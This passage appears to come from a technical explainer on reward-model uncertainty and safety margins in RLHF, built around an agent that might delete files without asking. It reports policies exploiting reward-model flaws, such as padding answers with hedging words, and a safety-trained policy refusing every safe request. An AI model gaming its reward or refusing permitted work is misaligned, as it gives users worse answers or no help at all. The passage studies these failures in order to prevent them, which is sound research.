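| Method | Main cost | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Members with different pretraining | A pretraining run and a reward-model run for each | Effects of pretraining, data order and the new scoring layer |
| One pretrained model, trained several times | A reward-model run for each member | Effects of data order and the new scoring layer |
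| One shared body with several heads | About one reward-model run | Different readings of the same internal features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One reward-model run, but several scorings per response | Dependence on particular parts of one network |

The heads are small scoring layers on one large network, like the ten that Banerjee and colleagues trained. Their first complete reward model took 51 hours to train on four GPUs, and the ten heads took another 7 hours. Ten complete models would have needed about 510 hours at that rate, and about 90 gigabytes of storage instead of 9.3.

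Several reward heads on a shared body take less compute than separate reward models and can work about as well against overoptimization. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three complete reward models with three such heads, taking the minimum score in both cases. Policies trained against either ensemble received similar scores from a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. The test used one dataset and models of 1.3 billion parameters.

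That result doesn't show that three heads can find near-ties as well as three separate models. If the shared body doesn't distinguish asking from politeness, for example, the error affects every head, so the heads may agree on a margin that another pretrained model would reverse.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, usually during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed leaving it on after training and using the variation between repeated predictions as a measure of uncertainty. To measure a margin this way, a developer should switch off the same units for both responses, since otherwise the difference between their scores includes noise unrelated to the choice. Because all the predictions come from small alterations to one trained network, they can't show what another pretraining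 run would have learned. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to miss errors far from the training data, as ensembles do.

Another method, which *RewardUQ* calls a Bayesian linear head, uses a formula to compute uncertainty from how much the training comparisons varied along the features that separate two responses. In the earlier example, a person always chose a large red box over a small blue one. Suppose there are 1,000 such comparisons, and each pair is described by its differences in size and color. With a standard prior on the weights, the uncertainty in the margin is about 0.03 for another pair like those in training. For a large blue box against a small red one, it is 1.4, because no comparison separated size from color. The method could flag the same gap in the training data for a curt response that asks and a polite one that deletes, but only if the model's internal features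 distinguish asking from politeness.

*RewardUQ* compared this method with multiple heads, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of LoRA adapters. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but multiple heads beat it on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the body fixed improved considerably when that body came from an existing reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that dropout and ensembles usually helped identify reliable predictions, but not consistently across datasets. Neither paper reports separate results for near-tied pairs.

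### Choosing new labels by disagreement

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that labeling the pairs on which ensemble members disagreed most made a reward model no more accurate than labeling randomly chosen pairs. They tested this on comparisons of summaries, repeatedly drawing 16 and requesting a label for the one on which the members' predicted preferences varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. Choosing pairs with predictions closest to 50% didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suspect that this favors pairs on which people are divided, so each new label is mostly noise.

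To find out why disagreement failed, the researchers took their labels from a trained reward model, so they knew the correct preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The researchers think the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. In an earlier experiment on simulated robots and Atari games, where the reward models were trained from scratch, a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

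Later tests have had mixed results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of small reward heads on a shared frozen model to compare ways of choosing which two responses to label for each prompt. The table shows each method's improvement over the same starting model.

| How the method chose pairs | Reward-model score on RewardBench 2 | Average score of the fine-tuned policy |
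|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Highest uncertainty | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on the reward-model test and 0.008 on the policy tests as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than random selection for the reward model and worse for the policy. Pairs with a large expected gap worked best, probably because their labels contain less noise. In simulated control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also found that selecting by disagreement did much worse than random selection on two of twelve tasks, enough to make the method's average result look unfavorable.

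These studies tried to improve average performance with a fixed number of labels. A developer with a disputed choice about deleting files wants to settle that one choice. Random comparisons of summaries or recipes won't do that, even if they raise a benchmark score. The negative results are a good reason not to build a whole dataset from disputed pairs, but they don't show that labeling a particular dangerous pair is a waste.

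### What to do with a flagged choice

A flag means that the reward models don't reliably separate two behaviors. The remedy depends on why.

Developers can collect labels when informed people would probably agree. This doesn't have to be expensive. If each judge prefers asking 88% of the time, a majority of eleven independent judges will choose deleting less than once in a thousand tries. If they split six to five, the developer learns that the difficulty lies in the choice itself and not only in the reward models. The judges need the relevant facts, such as whether a backup exists.

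**A written rule** is suitable when the decision should depend on a fact that software can check. "Ask before deleting a file that has no other copy" would decide the project files case without a learned score. It would also cover the tax records, which the ensemble did not flag. Rules work less well when the relevant fact is a matter of judgment, such as whether a joke is cruel.

The developer can **abstain** when the behaviors are truly tied or nobody can yet say which is better, either by leaving the pair out of training or by giving both behaviors the same reward. This keeps noise from determining which behavior training favors, but it also tends to preserve whatever the reference model did. An agent that asked about the project files one time in ten would probably still ask about that often. Abstaining is therefore a poor choice when one of the behaviors could do serious harm.

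**A person or a stronger judge can decide** when the answer depends on the individual case. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a training method that sends uncertain pairs to a more capable AI judge and uses its answers directly in the policy update. Those answers could also serve as training data for the reward model. After deployment, the agent can ask the user, who may know whether the project files are worthless or the only record of a year's work.

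Unflagged choices also need some checking, since an error shared by all the models produces no disagreement. A developer can have informed people review a random sample of the pairs on which all the models agree, plus extra pairs from requests where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

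## Stopping meaningless score differences from steering the policy

Labeling every flagged pair would be expensive and often pointless, because many of the pairs really are tied. If nobody cares whether the cat is called Ash or Smoky, the developer only needs to keep the policy from consistently choosing one name because the reward model scores it slightly higher. The developer can do this by changing what the policy maximizes, grouping the scores, letting judges report ties, or adding a small reward that deliberately breaks the tie. Each method can do harm when close scores hide a large real difference, as they do with the family photographs.

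### A bonus for spreading out choices

Entropy regularization adds a bonus to the objective when the policy spreads its choices out:

maximize: average reward + α × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the policy divides its probability among the options, and α sets the strength of the bonus. With two options, entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same one and peaks at 0.69 when the split is even. The best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(value/α). For a single choice between asking and deleting, this gives the same odds as a KL penalty with β = α and a reference model that asks half the time. At α = 0.05, the agent asks 60% of the time if asking has a margin of 0.02.

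Xu proves that the bonus removes the sudden jump at a tie. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best policy in any situation moves by at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

in total variation distance, where γ is the discount factor. As before, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). The exponential formula then turns values into probabilities without any sharp corners. With two options, a change of up to δ in each value changes the margin by up to 2δ. The probability curve is never steeper than 1/(4α), so the probability moves by at most δ/(2α). Setting δ to ε/(1 − γ) gives the bound.

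The disk request comes close to this limit. Swapping the two scores changes each by 0.02, so with α = 0.05 and γ = 0 the policy can move by at most 20 percentage points, and it moves by 19.7. For an agent that acts in many steps, with γ = 0.9, the bound rises to 2, which places no limit on the distance because the distance can't exceed 1. The developer would need α = 0.5 to get the 20-point limit back.

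This stability makes the agent's behavior more random. At α = 0.05, the agent still deletes the photographs without asking 40% of the time, and a larger α brings that closer to half. The bonus also weakens clear preferences. With α = 0.5, the agent would delete without asking 1.8% of the time even if asking scored 2 higher. Xu acknowledges this drawback and notes that flawed content still has a real chance of appearing if its reward is nearly the best available.

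An entropy bonus also spreads probability across responses rather than behaviors. Suppose the agent has one way to ask before deleting the files and nine ways to announce that it has deleted them, all with the same reward. The best policy under the bonus gives each of the ten responses a probability of 10%, so it deletes without asking 90% of the time.

The bonus is hard to use with language models. An agent playing an Atari game has about ten actions, as *TRE* (2026) points out, while a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of 150,000. At most 1,000 of those tokens can have a probability of 0.001 or higher, so at least 149,000 have a lower one. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) uses this argument to show how much of the bonus can go to unlikely tokens. Most of these tokens make no sense at that point in the text, and one bad token can derail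 a long chain of reasoning. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, only about 37% of 1,000-token responses will be free of mistakes.

The usable range of α is therefore narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter math model trained normally with α at 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded by step 40. The right α also depends on the data. In *Magistral* (2025), entropy fell in a run on math problems but rose out of control in a run with the same α on a mix of math and code. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes computing the entropy bonus over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting α automatically.

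To keep a reward change of 0.02 from moving the disk agent by more than 10 percentage points, α would have to be 0.1, twenty times the strength that destabilized the math model. The comparison is rough because reward scales differ and the math model's runs applied the bonus to each token. Still, it suggests that Xu's bound helps little in practice at the strengths developers can use with language models.

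### Grouping scores that are probably equal

Viswanathan and colleagues leave the policy's objective alone and round the scores. Their method, reward clustering, needs no new training of the reward model. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Score each response several times with dropout switched on, to estimate how much its score varies. Viswanathan and colleagues used four passes and a dropout rate of 2%.
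2. For each pair of responses, compute the probability that their scores differ by less than a threshold Δ.
3. Merge the responses into clusters, closest first, so that every pair within a cluster has a probability above a cutoff p*.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its cluster, a whole number.

The second step treats the errors as independent bell curves. If two scores are d apart and have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

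P(difference < Δ) = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Seven of the Wimbledon answers illustrate the effect. For the reward model Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If we assume every score has a standard deviation of 2, two responses can share a cluster when their scores are less than about 7.6 apart.

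| Answer | Skywork V1 score | Correct? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | −1.3 | Yes | 1 |
| Barbora Strýcová | −1.7 | Yes | 1 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | −8.2 | Yes | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | −15.4 | Yes | 0 |
| Jack Sock | −18.8 | No | 0 |
| Robert Farah | −19.3 | Yes | 0 |
| Martina Hingis | −21.9 | No | 0 |

Djokovic no longer has an advantage over Hsieh, but Cabal and Farah now tie with two wrong answers.

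The ranks can also be fragile, because a small change in one score can alter the ranking of two answers. If Hsieh's score were 0.8 lower, Hsieh would join Cabal in a middle cluster, one rank below Djokovic and one above the wrong answers. Clustering removes the effect of small differences within a cluster, but a small change near a cluster's edge can move an answer into a different cluster.

The method also merges scores only when they are probably close, so it can miss scores that the reward model can't reliably separate. If each standard deviation were 10 instead of 2, two responses with nearly identical scores would have only a 52% chance of being within 10 points of each other. The method would not merge them, and training would still favor whichever scored slightly higher.

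On the Ties prompts of RewardBench 2, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability:

| Reward model | Specificity before | Specificity after | Discriminative ability before | Discriminative ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 78.5% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
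| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 56.0% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

The Skywork models lost little from the trade, but they also gained little. GRM changed most. The share of prompts on which it scored every correct answer above every wrong one fell from 83.3% to 35.3%, since a prompt fails that test if even one correct answer ties with a wrong one. Averaging the dropout passes without clustering didn't improve specificity, so the benefit came from the clustering. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* using only 13 handwritten prompts, and better settings may exist.

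### Policies trained on clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw to test whether clustering stops a policy from learning an irrelevant habit. In 80% or 90% of the model's training comparisons, one response followed the user's instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

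Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then worse. With 20% hedging comparisons, they filled their responses with hedging words. One policy answered a riddle with "a casino" and inserted "possibly" into sentence after sentence as training went on. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little more than before training but kept following instructions, and its answer to the riddle stopped changing by step 64. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% hedging comparisons but failed badly with 20%.

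This is direct evidence that clustering can limit the effect of an unwanted preference. But the hedged response won every comparison of its kind, so the labels did not keep the margin for hedging small. Clustering would probably have helped less if the reward model had learned a margin larger than Δ.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models, raw and clustered, at two KL strengths and with three seeds. They tested the policies on instruction following and two sets of math problems, which gave 24 comparisons. Clustering did better in 10, and the other 14 showed no significant change. These are the average scores on MATH, the harder math test, where the model scored 47.2 before training:

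| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gains came where training on raw scores had made the model much worse. With ArmoRM, clustering prevented most of the damage, but the model still ended below its starting score. The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 counts as "no significant change" because it came from one failed run, in which the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Three seeds are too few to tell how often clustering leads to such failures. Still, chance is unlikely to explain ten improvements without a significant loss.

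Clustering made GRPO training take 15% longer on average. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that coarser rewards can also slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches. Every policy in their experiments was trained from the same base model with GRPO.

### How clustering can erase a safety difference

Suppose Skywork V1 gives asking about the photographs a score 5 points higher than deleting them without asking. If its scores followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, 99.3% of judges would prefer asking. With Δ = 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for each score, there is a 96% chance that the scores are within 10 points of each other, so the method gives both behaviors the same rank.

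If a GRPO group contains only these two behaviors, their equal ranks give the policy no reward signal. An agent that asked one time in ten would keep asking at that rate unless training on other prompts changed it. With the raw scores, the optimal policy at β = 1 would ask 94% of the time.

Ranks can also shrink a large difference. If asking scores 5, deleting the folder −8 and wiping the whole disk −60, the three behaviors get ranks of 2, 1 and 0. The 13-point gap between asking and deleting the folder and the 52-point gap between deleting the folder and wiping the disk both become a gap of one rank. Before training, a developer can run the clustering on matched pairs from a safety audit and count how many dangerous behaviors get the same rank as the safe ones.

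### Labels that allow ties and degrees

Some meaningless differences come from forcing judges to choose. A version of the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome lets them report a tie. If d is the score difference between A and B, then

- P(A preferred) = σ(d − log k)
- P(B preferred) = σ(−d − log k)
- P(tie) = the remaining probability

The constant k is greater than 1, and a larger k makes ties more likely. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied this model to preference learning. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for video, sets k to 5. At that value, the chance of a tie is 67% when two scores are equal and 38% when they differ by 2.

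A tie label pulls the scores together, which an ordinary comparison can't do. If the three indifferent judges from the earlier example can all report a tie, the best-fitting margin is zero instead of 0.69. According to *Reward Lightning*, the ordinary model often gives tied pairs sizable margins, while the version with ties keeps those margins near zero and still gives clear wins wide margins.

Judges can also report how much better a response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains on seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". Each level covers a range of score differences, and training learns the boundaries together with the scores. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 1 to 3. That label then pulls the difference toward 2, whether it started at 0.5 or 6. The ordinary loss would keep pushing the scores apart.

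Training needs a penalty on the size of the boundaries. Otherwise, once every difference lies in the right range, scaling up all scores and boundaries together keeps lowering the loss, so they grow without limit.

The graded model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its worst error was under 2.5 points, compared with about 20. Its advantage over other ways of using graded labels was less consistent, with the best average in three of six RewardBench settings. Adding boundaries to a finished reward model worked much worse than learning scores and boundaries together. The best attempt at adding them afterward predicted the strength of a preference to within one level on 48.7% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for joint training.

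*Beyond Binary Preferences* doesn't measure specificity or train any policies, so it doesn't show whether the graded model gives equally good responses equal scores or whether policies benefit. A margin close to zero is rarely exactly zero, and GRPO can magnify the remaining difference. A developer who uses GRPO may therefore need clustering as well as better labels.

The quality of the labels is also limited by what the judges know. If they overlook the missing backup and mark the two behaviors "about equal", training will pull together two scores that should be far apart.

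### A reward that breaks the tie on purpose

Sometimes the developer does prefer one of the behaviors that the main reward treats as equal. One example is the length penalty that Xu describes as a tie-breaker. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each token of deviation from the requested length subtracts 0.0003. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used this penalty in *L1* to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with requested lengths drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

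The trained model's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length on math problems, but the error was 20% to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length control.

The penalty is tiny per token and acts only as a tie-breaker while the difference in length errors stays below about 3,333 tokens. Beyond that, it can outweigh correctness. For example, a correct answer that misses the requested length by 3,900 tokens earns −0.17, less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

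Aggarwal and Welleck avoid this in a second version, which sets a maximum length instead of a target. A wrong answer always earns zero. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, but never less than zero. Length can then change the order of correct answers without putting a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with both versions, for about 300 steps on the first and 100 on the second.

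GRPO makes the size of a tie-breaker hard to control because it rescales small rewards. *APR* (2026) shows that when every answer in a group is correct, halving a length penalty barely changes its effect.

The penalty can also make training discourage a correct answer when the group contains wrong ones. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), adding a length penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that a penalty of strength 0.01 was enough to make training collapse when it also applied to wrong answers. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removed this problem, but some runs still collapsed after correct answers became too short.

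### The disk request under each method

Suppose the reward model scores asking 0.02 higher both for the image previews, where the behaviors are equally good, and for the photographs, where they are far from equal.

| Method | Image previews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.05 | The agent varies its choice, which does no harm | The agent deletes without asking 40% of the time |
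| Reward clustering | Noise no longer creates a new habit | The agent keeps its old habit, even if that was to delete |
| Tie and graded labels | The margin moves toward zero | The margin widens if judges know there is no backup, and stays small if they don't |
| Tie-breaking reward | The agent makes the choice the developer prefers | The outcome depends on which behavior the reward favors |

The direction of a tie-breaking reward matters a great deal. If the initial policy splits evenly and β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.05 for asking raises the share of requests on which the agent asks from 60% to 80%. A developer who wants fewer interruptions might instead subtract 0.05 for each question, which seems sensible for the previews but lowers the share to 35% for the photographs.

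A bonus of 0.05 may also be too small to make the choice consistent. If the margin varies between retrained reward models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bonus reduces the share of models that favor deletion only from 46% to 36%. Reducing it to 2.5% takes a bonus of about 0.37, which would also override real preferences for deletion up to that size.

Entropy regularization and clustering use only the scores, so they can't treat the two folders differently when the scores are the same. Labels and tie-breaking rewards can add facts about the files. A developer can also use such facts to decide where to apply clustering. For example, if software can confirm that the computer will rebuild every file in a folder, the developer can cluster the scores for requests to delete such folders and leave the scores for all other deletions unchanged.

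## Whether to enforce margins on safety-critical choices

Clustering can keep an irreversible deletion separate from other actions, but it can't widen the gap in reward between asking and deleting. A developer who wants a wide gap has to build it into the reward, for example by training with a target margin, which is a minimum score difference between a safe behavior and an unsafe one.

### How wide the margin has to be

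The exact solution under the KL penalty shows how wide the gap must be when there is one unsafe action and one safe alternative. That solution multiplies the reference model's odds of the unsafe action by exp(−margin/β). To keep the action's probability at or below p, the resulting odds can't exceed p/(1 − p). Solving for the margin gives

margin ≥ β × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(π_ref(unsafe)/π_ref(safe))]

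Suppose that for every 10,000 requests about irreplaceable files, the developer will accept one deletion without asking. If β = 0.05 and the reference model asks half the time, the second logarithm is zero and the margin must be at least 0.05 × 9.21, or 0.46. That is 23 times the disk request's margin of 0.02.

| Highest acceptable chance of deletion | β = 0.05, reference asks half the time | β = 0.05, reference asks one time in ten | β = 1, reference asks half the time |
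|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 13.8 |

Making the deletion ten times rarer adds only about 2.3β to the margin. But at β = 1, the margins are far larger than ordinary comparisons can supply. A Bradley–Terry margin of 9.2 means that 99.99% of judges agree, but one mistaken click per thousand labels would limit the best-fitting margin to 6.9.

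The formula applies to the reward model that the policy trains against, on the prompt in question. If a developer has audited only similar prompts and each score may be off by up to ε, the margin may be 2ε smaller than it looks, so the developer should require 2ε more. With ε = 0.1, the required margin for the disk request rises from 0.46 to 0.66. If the developer plans to retrain the reward model and the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average margin has to be about 1.08 for 999 runs in 1,000 to reach 0.46.

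In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound for any number of responses. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every unsafe response. A penalty equal to the margin above plus the full range of the helpfulness scores is enough to keep the combined probability of those responses at or below p. The range is included because an unsafe response may be the most helpful one. If helpfulness scores span two points, the bound gives a penalty of 2.46 for the disk request.

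These results describe an ideal policy, but under GRPO, margins of 0.02 and 0.46 produce nearly the same update in a group that contains only asking and deleting. The wider margin still helps because errors are less likely to reverse it and small differences in tone or length are less likely to outweigh it.

### A target margin in the loss

The simplest method subtracts a fixed target m inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

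loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With m = 1, training pushes apart two responses whose scores differ by 1 as hard as it would push apart tied responses without the target. This doesn't guarantee a gap of 1, and a fixed target widens the gap least for close calls. If 55% of labels favor asking, the best-fitting gap rises from 0.20 to only 0.37, because the target applies in the opposite direction for the other 45%. If 88% favor asking, the gap rises from 2.0 to 2.9.

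A hinge loss, max(0, m − (r_chosen − r_rejected)), favors the full target margin m even when the labels are split. If 55% of labels prefer one behavior, the average loss is lowest when that behavior's reward is higher by m. If all the labels agree, training stops widening the gap once it reaches m. But if the majority is wrong, the hinge loss gives the wrong behavior the full margin.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was an early example of graded margins. Its developers set the target margin for each pair from annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred one response. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were clearly different. The ratings take extra annotation work, and annotators often use rating scales inconsistently.

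### Margins set from data

Chittepu and colleagues replace the ratings with a simpler judgment of which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might compare the choice between asking about the photographs and deleting them with the choice between Ash and Smoky as names for the cat, and judge that the first matters more. Training then pushes the photographs' margin above the cat names' current margin. The researchers had to cap these targets because unlimited ones made the loss explode.

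The experiments used a DPO version of the method, with a three-billion-parameter model and six seeds. With strength labels computed from existing scores, the method scored 81.9% on RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 71.5% for ordinary DPO and 71.2% for DPO with a fixed margin of 1. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels for a smaller set of 5,000 preferences, the method scored 62.5% on safety, slightly below ordinary DPO's 64.1%. The method's responses beat ordinary DPO's about 62% of the time in both settings, so a gain in average quality doesn't imply a gain in safety.

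Two other methods set margins automatically but follow opposite rules. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the target margin for pairs that the policy already separates clearly and lowers it for ambiguous pairs, on the theory that their labels are unreliable. This improved results on general chat benchmarks by 4.4% on average. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) raises the target margin for pairs with similar meanings and close scores, so that training focuses more on difficult distinctions. It reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

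The first rule would lower the target for the photographs if their scores were nearly equal. The second would raise it, but might also raise the target for Ash and Smoky. Neither rule uses information about harm, so neither can distinguish dangerous near-ties from harmless ones.

Annotators can supply that information by giving reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trains toward a more extreme target probability when the annotator cites safety. If the targets were 95% for safety reasons and 80% for other reasons, the best-fitting margins would be 2.9 and 1.4. But when both behaviors are unsafe, the target is 50%, which would push the rewards for deleting one folder and wiping the whole disk toward a tie. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model to rank violations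 by severity.

### Wider margins from best-of-N data

A developer can also widen margins by changing how the comparisons are made. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which a judge picks the best of N responses and the dataset pairs it with a rejected one. In a simplified version, the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If no single response is very common, the learned margin between two responses is then approximately

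(N − 1) × ln(F_A/F_B)

where F is the share of responses that score no higher than the one in question. Suppose asking is at the 50th percentile and deleting at the 49th. The margin is 0.02 with N = 2, 0.06 with N = 4 and 0.30 with N = 16.

The margin depends on how many responses rank between the two. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest including more mediocre responses in safety datasets, meaning ones that are flawed but not obviously dangerous. For the disk request, such a response could move the files to the trash without asking. If enough of these responses lower deletion to the 30th percentile while asking stays at the 50th, the margin with N = 4 rises to 1.5.

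They tested the idea on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels, using ten seeds. Adding more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. They didn't train policies. A larger N also has a drawback, because the comparisons concentrate on the best responses and provide little information about the rest. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. The theory also assumes that the judge always recognizes the best response. A judge who overlooks the missing backup would widen the margin in favor of deletion.

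### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards give a safety policy a direct role in the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has used it since GPT-4. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers break the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user".
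2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response.
3. Written rules rank the possible combinations. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance.
4. A small linear model turns the probabilities into a score, which is added to the ordinary reward.

Mu and colleagues fit the weights with a hinge loss and a target of 1, so a response that ranks higher under the rules should lead a lower-ranked one by at least 1 in total reward. They used 6,700 prompts with four artificial responses each, though about 300 prompts per category were enough. Fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. Researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the questions given to the grading model.

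The starting reward model had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. It didn't separate perfect refusals, bad refusals and disallowed answers at all, and adding the rule-based score put them in the right order. Mu and colleagues then trained large policies and had researchers judge the responses:

| Reward used in training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
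| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules made the model safer with little increase in refusals. The human comparisons made it safer still, but also made it refuse far more of the requests it should have answered.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that scores both responses on 100 rules and selects the rules on which they differ most. For the photographs, a rule about irreversible actions might separate two responses that look equally good overall.

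These experiments measured different things:

| Work | Pairs that get a wider margin | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Stronger preferences | Ranking of safety pairs and average quality, six seeds |
| Sun and colleagues | Pairs the policy already separates | Average chat quality |
| Li, Feng and colleagues | Similar responses with close scores | Reward-model accuracy and average quality |
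| Pukdee and colleagues | Pairs with many responses ranked between them | Reward-model accuracy on safety pairs, ten seeds |
| Mu and colleagues | Pairs that the rules rank differently | Unsafe answers and needless refusals, five late checkpoints |

Averaging checkpoints from the end of a run smooths out short-term fluctuations but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. We know of no study that measures how often an enforced margin prevents a safety-critical choice from changing between seeds.

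### The case for enforcement

For some choices, the developer knows before training starts which behavior is better, and so has no reason to let a few labels or a random seed decide. Ordinary comparisons don't record how much harm the wrong choice would cause, and a target margin adds that information.

A developer can also enforce margins on some choices and not others. Raising the margin on the photographs from 0.02 to 0.46 doesn't require a wider margin for cat names or image previews. The requirement is also easy to check, because the developer can run the margin audit before training the policy and count the test pairs that fall short.

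A wide margin also leaves room for later changes. Suppose three updates to the mix of rewards each reduce the lead of asking first over deleting without asking by 0.10. At β = 0.05, with an even starting split, a lead of 0.46 falls to 0.16, and the agent deletes without asking 4% of the time. A lead of 0.76 would fall to 0.46, which keeps the rate at one in 10,000.

Mu and colleagues' first reward model trained on human safety comparisons gave needless refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers to safe requests. The policy trained against it refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had seen many more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers then replaced one of the flawed responses to every safe request in the data with a refusal. After retraining, the policy no longer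 refused everything. They didn't isolate the effect of the margin, but the case shows that a policy can be completely one-sided even when the average scores are close.

### Objections and replies

**A reward model can inflate its scores without learning the distinction.** Multiplying every score by 23 turns a margin of 0.02 into 0.46, but it also multiplies the errors, so a score that could be wrong by 0.1 can now be wrong by 2.3. No multiplier can meet the requirement if the margin starts below 2ε. A network may also memorize the training pairs. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training with preferences still suffers from severe overfitting.

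DPO can produce another kind of empty margin because it depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. *Suan* (2026) notes that training can make the preferred response less likely. If asking, the preferred response, falls from 50% to 10% and deleting falls from 40% to 0.1%, the log of their ratio rises from 0.2 to 4.6, but other responses now have nearly 90% of the probability, and they may be worse.

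Developers can catch much of this by measuring normalized margins on new pairs and checking what the policy does. A loss that stops pushing the margin up once it reaches the target also makes score inflation less likely. Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, pulls the score difference toward a fixed value for this purpose.

If the labels wrongly favor one choice, as they might with deleting the tax records, enforcing a target margin makes the agent more likely to make that choice. At β = 0.05, an agent that starts from an even split deletes the records without asking 60% of the time when deletion leads by 0.02, and 99.99% of the time when it leads by 0.46. The tax records show that a majority vote isn't enough to justify a margin, so a developer should enforce margins only on pairs whose facts someone has checked.

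Written rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. The largest grading model in Mu and colleagues' tests judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the next largest only 74.8%. People also agreed with the automatic labels on only 85% of the requests those labels marked as safe to answer.

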